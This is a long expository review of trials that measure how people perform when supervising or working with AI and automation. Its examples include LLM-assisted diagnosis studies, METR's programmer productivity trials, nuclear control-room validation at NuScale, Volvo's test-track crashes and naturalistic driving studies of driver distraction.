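Clinicians should be better than patients at describing a case and judging the reply. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with a more structured arrangement, in which 70 clinicians used a custom GPT system that made its own diagnosis, compared it with theirs and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed.

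*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the third of these trials, studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions, saw the answer from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout and the medical sources it cited, and could then revise their own. The paper does not present the assistant as a separate arm, but its counts imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions the physicians made.

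| | AI tested | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI gives its opinion first | Custom GPT | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, clinician goes first | Custom GPT | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with sources | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Every combination of people and AI scored below the AI alone, although in *From Tool to Teammate* the shortfall was not statistically significant. The benefit over people alone varied widely. In Goh's trial, physicians using the AI scored two percentage points higher than physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

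How the advice is presented may explain some of the variation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, the format of the advice had a large effect overall, but neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved physicians' accuracy. People who know less also have more to gain. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students made the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4 percent without it.

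### Choosing whom to believe

The counts in Chanda's study make it possible to see why the team did worse than the assistant. The decisions that matter are those in which exactly one of the two was right at first. Let *a* be the share of these in which the AI was right, and *q* the share in which the person ended up with the right answer. Someone who always followed the AI would get a share *a* of them right, so the person improves on the AI only if:

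q > a

There were 219 such decisions. The assistant was right in 171 of them, so *a* was 78 percent. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141, so *q* was 64 percent. That was far better than the 22 percent they would have achieved by always keeping their own answer, but worse than the assistant alone. Choosing correctly in all 219 would have raised the team's overall accuracy to 94 percent.

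The condition may also explain why adding a person tends to hurt when the AI is the stronger partner: *a* is then high, which makes it harder to beat, as with the improved supply vehicle. As of late 2026, all the models in these trials are old. Newer ones would probably raise the team's score but make the team less likely to beat the AI alone, unless people also got better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

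The physicians erred more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 61 cases they stayed wrong although the assistant was right, and in 17 they gave up a correct answer when the assistant was wrong. The paper's title stresses false reliance, and abandoning a correct diagnosis may well do more harm. But a remedy that only made physicians more suspicious of the assistant would have added to the more common error.

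Citations helped physicians correct wrong answers but also led them to abandon right ones. When physicians were wrong and the assistant was right, they accepted its answer in 77 percent of cases if they thought a cited source supported it, and in 34 percent if they did not. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92 percent of cases without apparent support for the assistant's answer, but in only 35 percent with it. The 35 percent figure is based on just 23 decisions. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the assistant, so some of the overall improvement may have come from reconsideration alone.

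### Faster work and the feeling of it

Using AI can make people's decisions more accurate but slower. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case.

Users may not notice such a slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor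 Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They spent less time coding and searching, but used part of the time they saved to write prompts, wait for the AI and check its output.

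This is probably partly because the programmers knew their large, old projects very well, which left less for the AI to add. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google, in which 96 engineers completed a set task about 21 percent faster with the company's internal AI tools of summer 2024, though again with a wide margin of error. Neither trial tested the AI alone.

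By 2026 the slowdown had probably disappeared. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated its trial with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole programming tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time among ten of the original programmers and 4 percent less among 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The lower pay, 50 dollars an hour instead of 150, probably made this worse.

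When a team is tested over a long period, operators come to depend on the machine. It then becomes hard to recruit the people-only arm, and those who agree are no longer typical. Testers of the supply vehicle should therefore measure remote driving before the self-driving mode comes into use.

Surveys are easy to run but give very different answers from trials. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean two-thirds less time per task. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. They were not the people in the trials, and some may really have gained that much. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group.

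### Is the better partner the right standard?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone observe that people who praise human-AI combinations usually assume the two together outperform either alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two. That reasoning holds only if people alone and AI alone are both options. Where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, the relevant comparison is with people alone, whom most combinations outperform.

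The same researchers would also accept lower average performance where a person prevents rare but extremely harmful errors, as in radiology or decisions about bail. Suppose the supply vehicle makes 400 minor errors and 20 severe ones in 10,000 unsupervised trips, and a supervisor changes this to 600 minor and 5 severe. The team is less accurate than the vehicle alone, but is the better choice if a severe error does more than about 13 times as much harm as a minor one.

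This argument is sound, but it requires evidence that supervisors prevent the severe errors, and getting that evidence takes large trials. Testers would need about 8,700 trips with a supervisor and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 20 to 5. Even the largest of the medical trials was inconclusive. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients in Kenya, whose clinical officers worked with or without a language model between April and July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the model and 2.0 percent without it. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 percent increase.

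The AI-only arm is still necessary when a person is kept in charge for accountability. A hospital that is not allowed to leave diagnosis to software can learn from that arm whether its doctors are rejecting good advice. If they are, a better display or more training may help.

### One arrangement, one sitting

Nearly all these trials tested a person in the loop. In just three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the designers assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (*g* = 0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Combinations that divided the work also did better in the 2026 analysis, though those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

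Participants also had little chance to learn to work with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten included feedback. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, those with feedback tended to find that the combination outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), while those without feedback tended to find a loss (*g* = −0.31). The positive figure is uncertain, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern may have another cause.

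With longer experience, a team could perform better as people learn where the AI fails, or worse as they stop checking its output. Thirty trials in one sitting are too few to show which effect is larger.

None of the trials described here deliberately changed the level of autonomy during a task, so they did not measure takeovers. METR's first trial comes closest, because the programmers could choose when to use the AI. They kept using it even though it slowed them down, and Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about its usefulness among the likely causes of the slowdown. An operator who decides when the supply vehicle drives itself could make the same mistake. In the later trial, some programmers left an agent to work while they did an unrelated task, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken.

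## Full-crew simulator tests and live trials

In most trials of medical chatbots and programming tools, one person worked with one AI, often in a single session. The designers of a nuclear control room or a military vehicle must show that a trained crew can run the complete system, even when several things go wrong at once. They test crews in simulators that reproduce the entire workplace, on closed tracks, in test flights and in field exercises. These tests are closer to real work than laboratory experiments are, but they are expensive, so few people take part.

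### Testing a control room together with its crew

The nuclear industry tests operators and machine as one unit through integrated system validation, which John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory describes in a keynote published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021). Performance-based tests check whether hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation of the plant. The control room fails validation if the crew can't use it to bring the plant to a safe state in time.

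*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), which engineers usually call NUREG-0711, is the guidance that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to review how an applicant has designed for its operators. It divides the work into planning and analysis, design, verification and validation, and finally implementation and operation. An earlier report, *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393; O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), provides the technical basis for the validation test.

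A validation team cannot test every future crew on every possible event, so it has to generalise from a sample. *Methodological issues in the validation of complex human-machine systems*, a paper from Brookhaven and the NRC, identifies three things the test has to represent: the integrated system, the events it must handle, and its performance.

For a test to represent the system, the simulator must behave like the plant and the crews must resemble its future operators. If the engineers who built the supply vehicle also operated it in the validation test, they would recognise faults that would baffle a depot operator.

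Choosing events is harder because conditions combine. Suppose the supply vehicle's testers care about fog, a wet track, a weak radio link, a second vehicle to supervise and the end of a long shift. Each condition is present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. Testing one condition at a time would miss an operator who can handle fog or a second vehicle, but not both at once. Six well-chosen trips can cover every pairing of any two conditions, although some combinations of three would go untested.

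Test events should include failures of the automation as well as failures of the equipment it controls. The dispute over Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews is about this distinction.

Testers should write down the pass criteria before the first run. Suppose the vehicle reaches the ford six seconds after requesting a takeover, and the safety engineers want every operator to stop it within five. If the slowest operator takes 5.8 seconds, testers without a written limit could easily persuade themselves that six seconds had been the right limit all along.

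Adding pass criteria also makes a sound design more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each of ten independent criteria, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. Testers can instead base the pass or fail decision on a few outcomes, such as whether the vehicle stopped before the water, and use measures of workload, situation awareness and communication to explain why a crew passed or failed.

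After a failure, testers have to find the cause before they run the event again. If three crews all overlook the same alarm, the display is probably the cause, but if only one does, the cause could be the display, the training or that crew. Passing on a repeat run proves little, because a team that fails an event 30 percent of the time has a 91 percent chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and on the second attempt it also knows what is coming. After changing the display, testers should use a fresh crew or a different version of the event.

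### Twelve reactors and six operators

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, wanted six licensed operators to run 12 reactors from one control room. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it tested this staffing plan in its simulator over two weeks in August 2016, and the NRC audited one of those weeks. Two crews independently worked through the same three scenarios while licensed operators and human factors engineers watched.

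NuScale chose events with the highest workload, risk and potential effect on safety. These events included accidents that the plant's design must withstand, more severe accidents, and disturbances affecting several reactors at once. The multi-reactor disturbances matter most for such a small crew, because an operator who can handle any one reactor may still lose track of the others.

The company prepared differently for the full validation, which came later. NuScale (2020) reports that the company hired operators for the test in December 2017, trained them much as it would a licence class, and formed three crews. The test used 12 full-scope scenarios, and the company sent its results to the NRC in March 2019.

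Before the test, NRC staff audited how NuScale had sampled the operating conditions, staffed the validation team and designed the runs, so that the company could correct any problems first. They audited the work again in 2019, partly to clarify how the results settled questions left open in their safety evaluation. The NRC's *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power* records that this second audit met all its objectives. An early audit, like a written pass criterion, is useful because nobody yet knows which scenarios would make the design look good.

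Even perfect results from so few crews leave a lot of uncertainty. If two crews each passed three scenarios and the six runs were independent, the true failure rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 39 percent, by the 95 percent upper bound used for missed failures. If three crews each passed all 12 scenarios, the bound for 36 independent runs would be 8 percent. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs by the same crew, the 36 runs would be equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 23 percent.

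These bounds apply to scenarios that NuScale chose because they were hard, and such events should be very rare at a plant. The validation is also only part of the safety case. It is most useful for finding flaws that would affect most crews, such as a procedure that takes longer than the time available. A flaw that defeats half of all crews has an 87.5 percent chance of defeating at least one of three, but the chance is only 14 percent for a flaw that defeats one crew in 20.

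Validation at the end of a project also finds flaws when they are most expensive to fix. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory therefore recommend validating a control room throughout its design, not only in the late integrated test. The NRC can also accept the design process before the design is finished. For example, NRC staff found that the process for a later NuScale plant, the US460, gave reasonable assurance that the final control room would comply. A crew still has to show that it can operate the finished room, because the finding covers only how the company designs it.

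Crews in this kind of test largely lack the familiarity that comes from years of routine operation. The crews were hired at most 15 months before NuScale submitted the results, and they spent part of that time training. They also knew that something would go wrong in the scenarios, whereas an operator in a plant's fifth uneventful year has little reason to expect trouble on a particular shift. Testers could approximate normal operation slightly better by running some full shifts in which nothing happens, so that crews cannot treat the start of a session as a warning.

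### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test by Volvo Cars researchers in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable driving automation on a test track in Sweden. The test began with a quiet period of 30 minutes, during which each driver followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The car in front then swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable copy of a stationary car or a full rubbish bag.

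The automation braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. It neither braked nor gave a warning for the other 76, and 21 of those drivers (28 percent) hit the object. The 95 percent confidence interval for their crash rate is about 19 to 39 percent.

The researchers had taken precautions that a car maker might expect to prevent this. They told all 76 drivers to supervise at all times, explained that they might have to respond to objects in the lane, and gave 60 of them classroom training on the automation's limits about a week earlier. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used the video recordings to work out when each driver reacted.

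| | Drivers who crashed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Free to take hands off | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Met the stationary car | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Met the rubbish bag | 13 of 46 | 28% |
| High trust, rated after the event | 21 of 46 | 46% |
| Low trust, rated after the event | 0 of 26 | 0% |

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no measurable difference. Those drivers began steering a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for equally trained drivers without the requirement. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on crashes, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 17 percentage points fewer to 25 more. Pipkorn and colleagues also note that having hands on the wheel might help in other emergencies, such as when the automation suddenly steers the wrong way.

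Watching the road did not prevent crashes either. The object first became visible about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, but the leading car then hid it until about three seconds remained. All but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. A camera that checked only gaze direction would have classed them as attentive.

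Drivers' gaze earlier in the drive was more informative. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis in which 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. An unusually fixed stare and slow responses to reminders also signaled higher risk. Before using low attention as a warning sign, testers would need to know how common it is among drivers who don't crash.

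Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but thought the car would deal with it. In interviews after the drive, almost all of those who had crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. These drivers may have taken in the object and still waited for the car to act, unlike the students in Manzey's capsule experiment who opened the right readings but mostly failed to take them in.

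Drivers rated their trust in the automation's ability to handle the object only after they had hit or avoided it, so the almost perfect match between trust and crashes in the table may partly reflect the outcome. Someone who has just driven into an inflatable car can excuse the crash by saying that they relied on the automation, and someone who swerved has evidence that they did not. The timing of the drivers' actions is better evidence because it does not depend on memory. High-trust drivers began steering 0.8 seconds later than low-trust drivers, or about 16 metres further on at 70 kilometres an hour. Pipkorn and colleagues report an association between trust and late reactions but do not claim that one caused the other.

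The experiment also doesn't show that 30 reliable minutes created this trust. All 76 drivers encountered the object after the same length of time, and some may have trusted the car just as much when they got in. Testing whether trust grew during the drive would have required a group that encountered the object after two minutes. A group that drove manually would have shown how many people hit an object that appears three seconds ahead without automation.

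### Trust by phase of flight

Test flights last longer and the danger is real, but far fewer people take part. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies a small two-seat aeroplane that the Canadian company Ribbit equipped to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A pilot can sit in the cockpit or supervise from the ground, and can take over from either place. Between 2021 and 2023, Ribbit collected about 200 hours of data in summer and winter, and in crosswinds up to the strongest the aeroplane's manufacturer had demonstrated. The company flew every test in simulation first, a precaution that complements hazard analysis.

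Ribbit made these flights to develop and demonstrate the aircraft, and nobody recorded trust at the time. Two test pilots and three engineers who had taken part later watched the cockpit videos alongside the flight data and estimated how much they had trusted the automation at each moment, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust). They also estimated a threshold, the amount of trust they had needed to leave the automation in control. In the model that Wang and colleagues apply, the pilot intervenes when trust is below the threshold.

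During taxi, both the risk and the threshold were low. Pilots still sometimes took over because they became impatient with automation that accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. On the take-off run, the threshold rose with speed, vibration and workload, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the automation. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off reduced trust even when it was safe. The threshold fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from an engine failure.

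Trust grew slowly during the cruise, where the automation always gave a smoother ride and a more precise flight path than the pilot. The one exception was measuring the aircraft's stability, which required the crew to shake it with repeated control movements. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they made them by hand, although they knew the automation had finer control. The threshold rose fastest and reached its highest values during landing.

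The model helps explain why a count of interventions is a poor measure of trust. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 throughout a flight, while the threshold is 0.2 during taxi and 0.8 on final approach. The pilot intervenes only on approach, even though trust is the same in both phases. Likewise, the supply vehicle's operator might stop it every time at the ford but never on gravel, without any change in trust.

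But the evidence for the model is partly circular. The pilots and engineers inferred their past trust partly from when the pilot had disengaged the automation. If they marked trust as low because the pilot took over, the curves will show takeovers when trust is low. Knowing how a flight ended may also have affected their memory of its tense moments. The curves usefully describe what experienced crews think about, but Wang and colleagues say that such models cannot yet make detailed quantitative predictions.

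To detect excess trust, testers would also need to know how reliable the automation is in each phase of flight. Most flight time is cruise, so a pilot who has watched 100 smooth hours may have seen only a few minutes of automatic touchdowns in a strong crosswind. Smooth cruising is little evidence that the automation can handle those landings, so testers should count successful landings separately from hours flown.

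### Pilots who direct other aircraft

Researchers can also record signs of trust while a pilot is flying, so they don't have to rely on what the pilot remembers months later. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Air Combat Evolution programme used test aircraft that included L-29 jet trainers and the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, report that the programme assessed trust from pilots' eye movements and their use of the AI's interface.

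In Scielzo and Lin's own study, 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each directed four simulated uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences from an F-16 simulator. In every mission, they had to decide which of five radar signals came from real targets rather than decoys. A tablet in the cockpit combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score, and the experimenters made some of these scores misleading. Participants could inspect the separate sensor readings before deciding, and learned after each decision whether it was right.

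Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds. Average trust was 3.8 in the two missions classed as having good advice and 2.4 in the two with bad advice. Participants also followed a larger share of the recommendations when the advice was good. On average, their trust moved in the right direction, at least while they received immediate feedback, which a pilot in combat might not get.

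Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations set a level of trust that later ones did not significantly change. This would matter for testing, since an operator whose first day went well might ignore later failures. But their results section describes one good mission as three accurate recommendations followed by two misleading ones, and one bad mission as three misleading followed by two accurate. The missions therefore differed in both the amount of accurate advice and its order. The paper's description of the design also conflicts with the results section, listing all five recommendations in the good mission as misleading. Testing the claim about first impressions requires another experiment, with the same number of errors placed early for some people and late for others.

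The tablet ratings also had no significant relationship with how well participants identified targets. Trust scores from a longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (r = 0.41), but good advice would raise both, so the correlation does not show that either affected the other.

The attempt to measure trust from physiological signals mostly failed because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wristband's signal, and the researchers could use only the pilots' heart data. Heart rate changed slightly around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to infer one pilot's trust at a given moment.

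### Good scores without the autonomy

The US Army's Wingman demonstration developed ways to study crews who fire weapons from robotic vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, followed that work with a study of a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado. In 2020, four two-person crews, each with an operator and a gunner, controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside a crewed armoured vehicle. Experienced evaluators scored the crews in seven live-fire engagements, and a crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each.

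On scores alone, most of these human-machine teams looked ready, as the crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Two crews qualified in all seven of their engagements and a third qualified in six. The least experienced crew qualified in only three because it was slow to find and engage targets.

The soldiers had little trust in the robotic vehicle. On a scale from 1 to 7, the vehicle operators rated it 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability, and the gunners rated it 3.5 and 2.0. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training on the automation. The vehicle had technical faults, and safety rules limited its speed when it drove itself.

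Because the crews often chose not to use the autonomy, their gunnery scores are weak evidence of how well they would shoot while relying on it. A test report should state how long the team spent at each level of autonomy and give separate results for each level. Otherwise the army might approve a self-driving mode based on scores that crews achieved while driving remotely.

Gunners also rated the vehicle's self-driving poorly, although they did not operate it. They may have picked up the opinion from the operator beside them. If trust spreads within a crew, eight ratings from four crews are not eight independent opinions, and one sceptical or overconfident soldier can shift the result for everyone. Brewer and colleagues also examined what crew members said to each other. Words such as "look" and "heard" made up 6 to 8 percent of the speech in most runs, but about 4 percent in the run with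 the lowest score. With only four transcripts, this pattern is just an idea for a future measure.

Trials like this one usually take place while the machine is still a prototype, so they are a poor test of whether crews come to trust it too much as they grow familiar with it. Crews have no reason to become complacent about a vehicle that keeps breaking down. The army would need to repeat the trial with experienced crews once the engineers had fixed most of the faults.

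### People who know they are in a test

Participants in all these trials had reason to expect something to happen. In the model of an ideal operator's checks, if the supply vehicle's operator expects one staged fault in a half-hour session, they should check ten times as often as someone who expects one fault in 50 hours. A test could therefore make supervision look much better than it would be in ordinary use.

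A safety driver has the opposite effect. If the operator believes a second person will catch nine of every ten faults, the expected harm from a late check falls by 90 percent, and the best interval between checks becomes about three times as long. But safety drivers are also supervisors who can miss a failure, as in the fatal crash of a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona.

The Volvo drivers had a safety driver and a test leader in the back seat. They might reasonably have assumed that neither would let the car hit anything, or that a rubbish bag on an otherwise empty test track was there to demonstrate what the automation could do. Either assumption would make crashes more likely than on a public road. But knowing that they were in a study may have lowered the rate by keeping them more alert. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the 28 percent crash rate should not be used as an estimate for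 real traffic. The result is still strong evidence that a person can look straight at a hazard and not act.

Testers can reduce these effects without putting anyone in danger. Victor and colleagues told drivers that the study was about their experience of autonomous driving. They revealed its real purpose afterwards and asked the drivers, who all worked for Volvo, not to tell their colleagues. A supply depot could go further and stage one fault during weeks of routine trips, with the vehicle at low speed and soft obstacles in its path. Operators would have to agree beforehand that such tests might happen, but they would not know when.

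### A live exercise and its virtual copy

The US Department of Defense's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation has used both kinds of test to try to get realism and control. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire, in which 114 soldiers planned with, watched or used armed drones and four-legged robots.

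The researchers spent a month with soldiers before, during and after field exercises in which units fought each other with simulated munitions. They fitted the soldiers with audio recorders and body cameras, and followed the platoons with other cameras. They then built a virtual version with the same terrain, controllers and weapons, and included the difficulties and mistakes that people and machines had caused in the wargame and the field. Twenty-six soldiers used it while the researchers measured their performance and how much they relied on the machines.

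Live trials are a good source of seeded failures because they produce the faults soldiers actually meet, whereas engineers at a desk tend to invent faults they already understand. If the supply vehicle mistakes a shadow for a ditch during a live trial, testers can reproduce that shadow for hundreds of operators in a simulator and vary how many uneventful hours come before it. In one field exercise, 11 members of a platoon rated their trust before training, after training and after each of two stages of missions, so the researchers can track the same people over time.

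The programme has had trouble with both its questionnaire and its equipment. The researchers wrote a trust survey for soldiers, and when they analysed the answers, the questions fell into four groups. One group contained positive statements about trust that counted in the opposite direction to the one expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the survey may not measure trust clearly, and blame some confusing questions. In the live-fire event, they had planned to compare groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers completed a round of practice with its weapon.

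Most of the recordings have not yet been analyzed, and Mezzacappa and colleagues do not yet report whether soldiers behaved the same way in the virtual copy as in the field. That comparison is essential because a simulator can reproduce the terrain and controllers but leave out the fear, noise and fatigue that change how people supervise a machine.

Comparing simulator and live results is also hard with small numbers. Suppose 70 percent of operators catch a seeded failure in the supply vehicle's simulator, and seven out of ten catch the same failure on the real track. Although the rates match, the 95 percent confidence interval for the track rate runs from about 40 to 89 percent. Ten live runs could expose a badly wrong simulator, but they could not confirm that its miss rate is accurate enough to set an autonomy boundary.

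## Observing how people use autonomous systems after release

Once a system is on sale, people use it for months, for their own purposes and usually without an experiment in mind. Researchers can then look for changes that take longer to develop than a laboratory session lasts, but they can't control who uses the system, when its software changes or when it makes a mistake.

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit ordinary cars with cameras and sensors, and people drive them as they normally would. Trained staff watch samples of the video and label what the driver was doing. The cars in the main studies had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, and most could also steer to stay in their lane. Drivers using both were on the loop, because they had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

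### Owners and borrowers

The AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) reports that researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compared recordings of 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year with recordings of 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks. Coders labelled clips of 10 or 15 seconds, some with both systems on and some with the systems available but unused.

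With both systems on, the owners had 50 percent higher odds of doing something besides driving than when they drove manually, and 80 percent higher odds of doing something that occupied their eyes or hands. Odds are the number of clips with a distraction divided by the number without one, so with 50 percent higher odds, an owner who was distracted in half the clips of manual driving would be distracted in 60 percent of the clips with automation. The borrowers, however, were distracted more often when driving manually.

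The researchers suggest that the borrowers were still in a "novelty" phase, in which people test the system, and that excess trust may develop later. This fits the idea that familiarity leads to excess trust, but the owners and borrowers were different people. The owners had chosen cars with these features and had no formal training, whereas the borrowers received detailed instruction. Either difference could have produced the result. Recording new owners in their first month and again in their twelfth would test the idea more directly.

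The recordings also don't show that the owners' distraction made them less safe. The owners had 147 safety-critical events, and the rate, adjusted for driving time, was not significantly higher with the systems on. It was higher among the borrowers, perhaps because they were exploring what the cars could do. But a distracted owner is at greatest risk when the automation fails, and a few dozen drivers may encounter very few such failures in a year.

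### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, has followed the same drivers over time. For *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent 20 volunteers a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90. The Volvo had Pilot Assist, which controls both speed and steering. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they used a phone, operated the car's electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

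IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that automation initially made little or no difference to how often drivers were disengaged. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged while using it as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to Reagan, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). That ratio is large partly because people almost never let go of the wheel when driving manually.

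In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from the ten Volvo drivers in that trial (group A) and added two new groups. For every second of motorway driving above 25 miles an hour, they recorded whether the driver was doing a task that required eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group A, distracted while driving manually | 12.1% | 16.8% |
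| Group A, distracted with Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B, distracted while driving manually | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group B, distracted with Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C, distracted while driving manually | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Group C, distracted with Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, group A | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, group B | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, group C | 18.0 | 7.9 |

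Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B, but only group B's increase was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for group B's increase in the odds of distraction runs from a factor of 1.2 to about 16, and the group's figure for the last two weeks comes from 36 minutes of driving, about nine of them distracted.

Familiarity may have affected group C even though its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. The nine drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, while those in group A averaged about ten minutes. If habits change within the first hour of use, the change would not show in group C's first average. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers recruited people who drove more on motorways for group C and emphasised the system's benefits in their training, and Volvo had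 updated the software twice by then. Testers who want to separate familiarity from such differences should at least count hours of use instead of weeks.

Drivers also used automation less in the second fortnight, and Reagan and colleagues think some tried it cautiously and then stopped using it. When cautious drivers stop, average distraction during automated driving can rise even if no driver becomes more distracted. Suppose five of the supply vehicle's operators look away 5 percent of the time while it drives itself, and five look away 25 percent of the time. If all ten use self-driving equally, the average is 15 percent. If the cautious five go back to remote driving, the average rises to 25 percent.

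Some of the real change in how people use these systems may be sensible. Carey's *Trust but Verify* describes later research for the AAA Foundation in which drivers' attention tended to drop after weeks of use, but they also used the systems more when the road was less demanding. Moray and Inagaki's ideal operator would do much the same.

### Learning the timing of a reminder

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people responded to a car's reminders to pay attention during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot system measured attention by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light, and then added sounds. As a last resort, it slowed the car and disabled automatic steering for the rest of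 the trip.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

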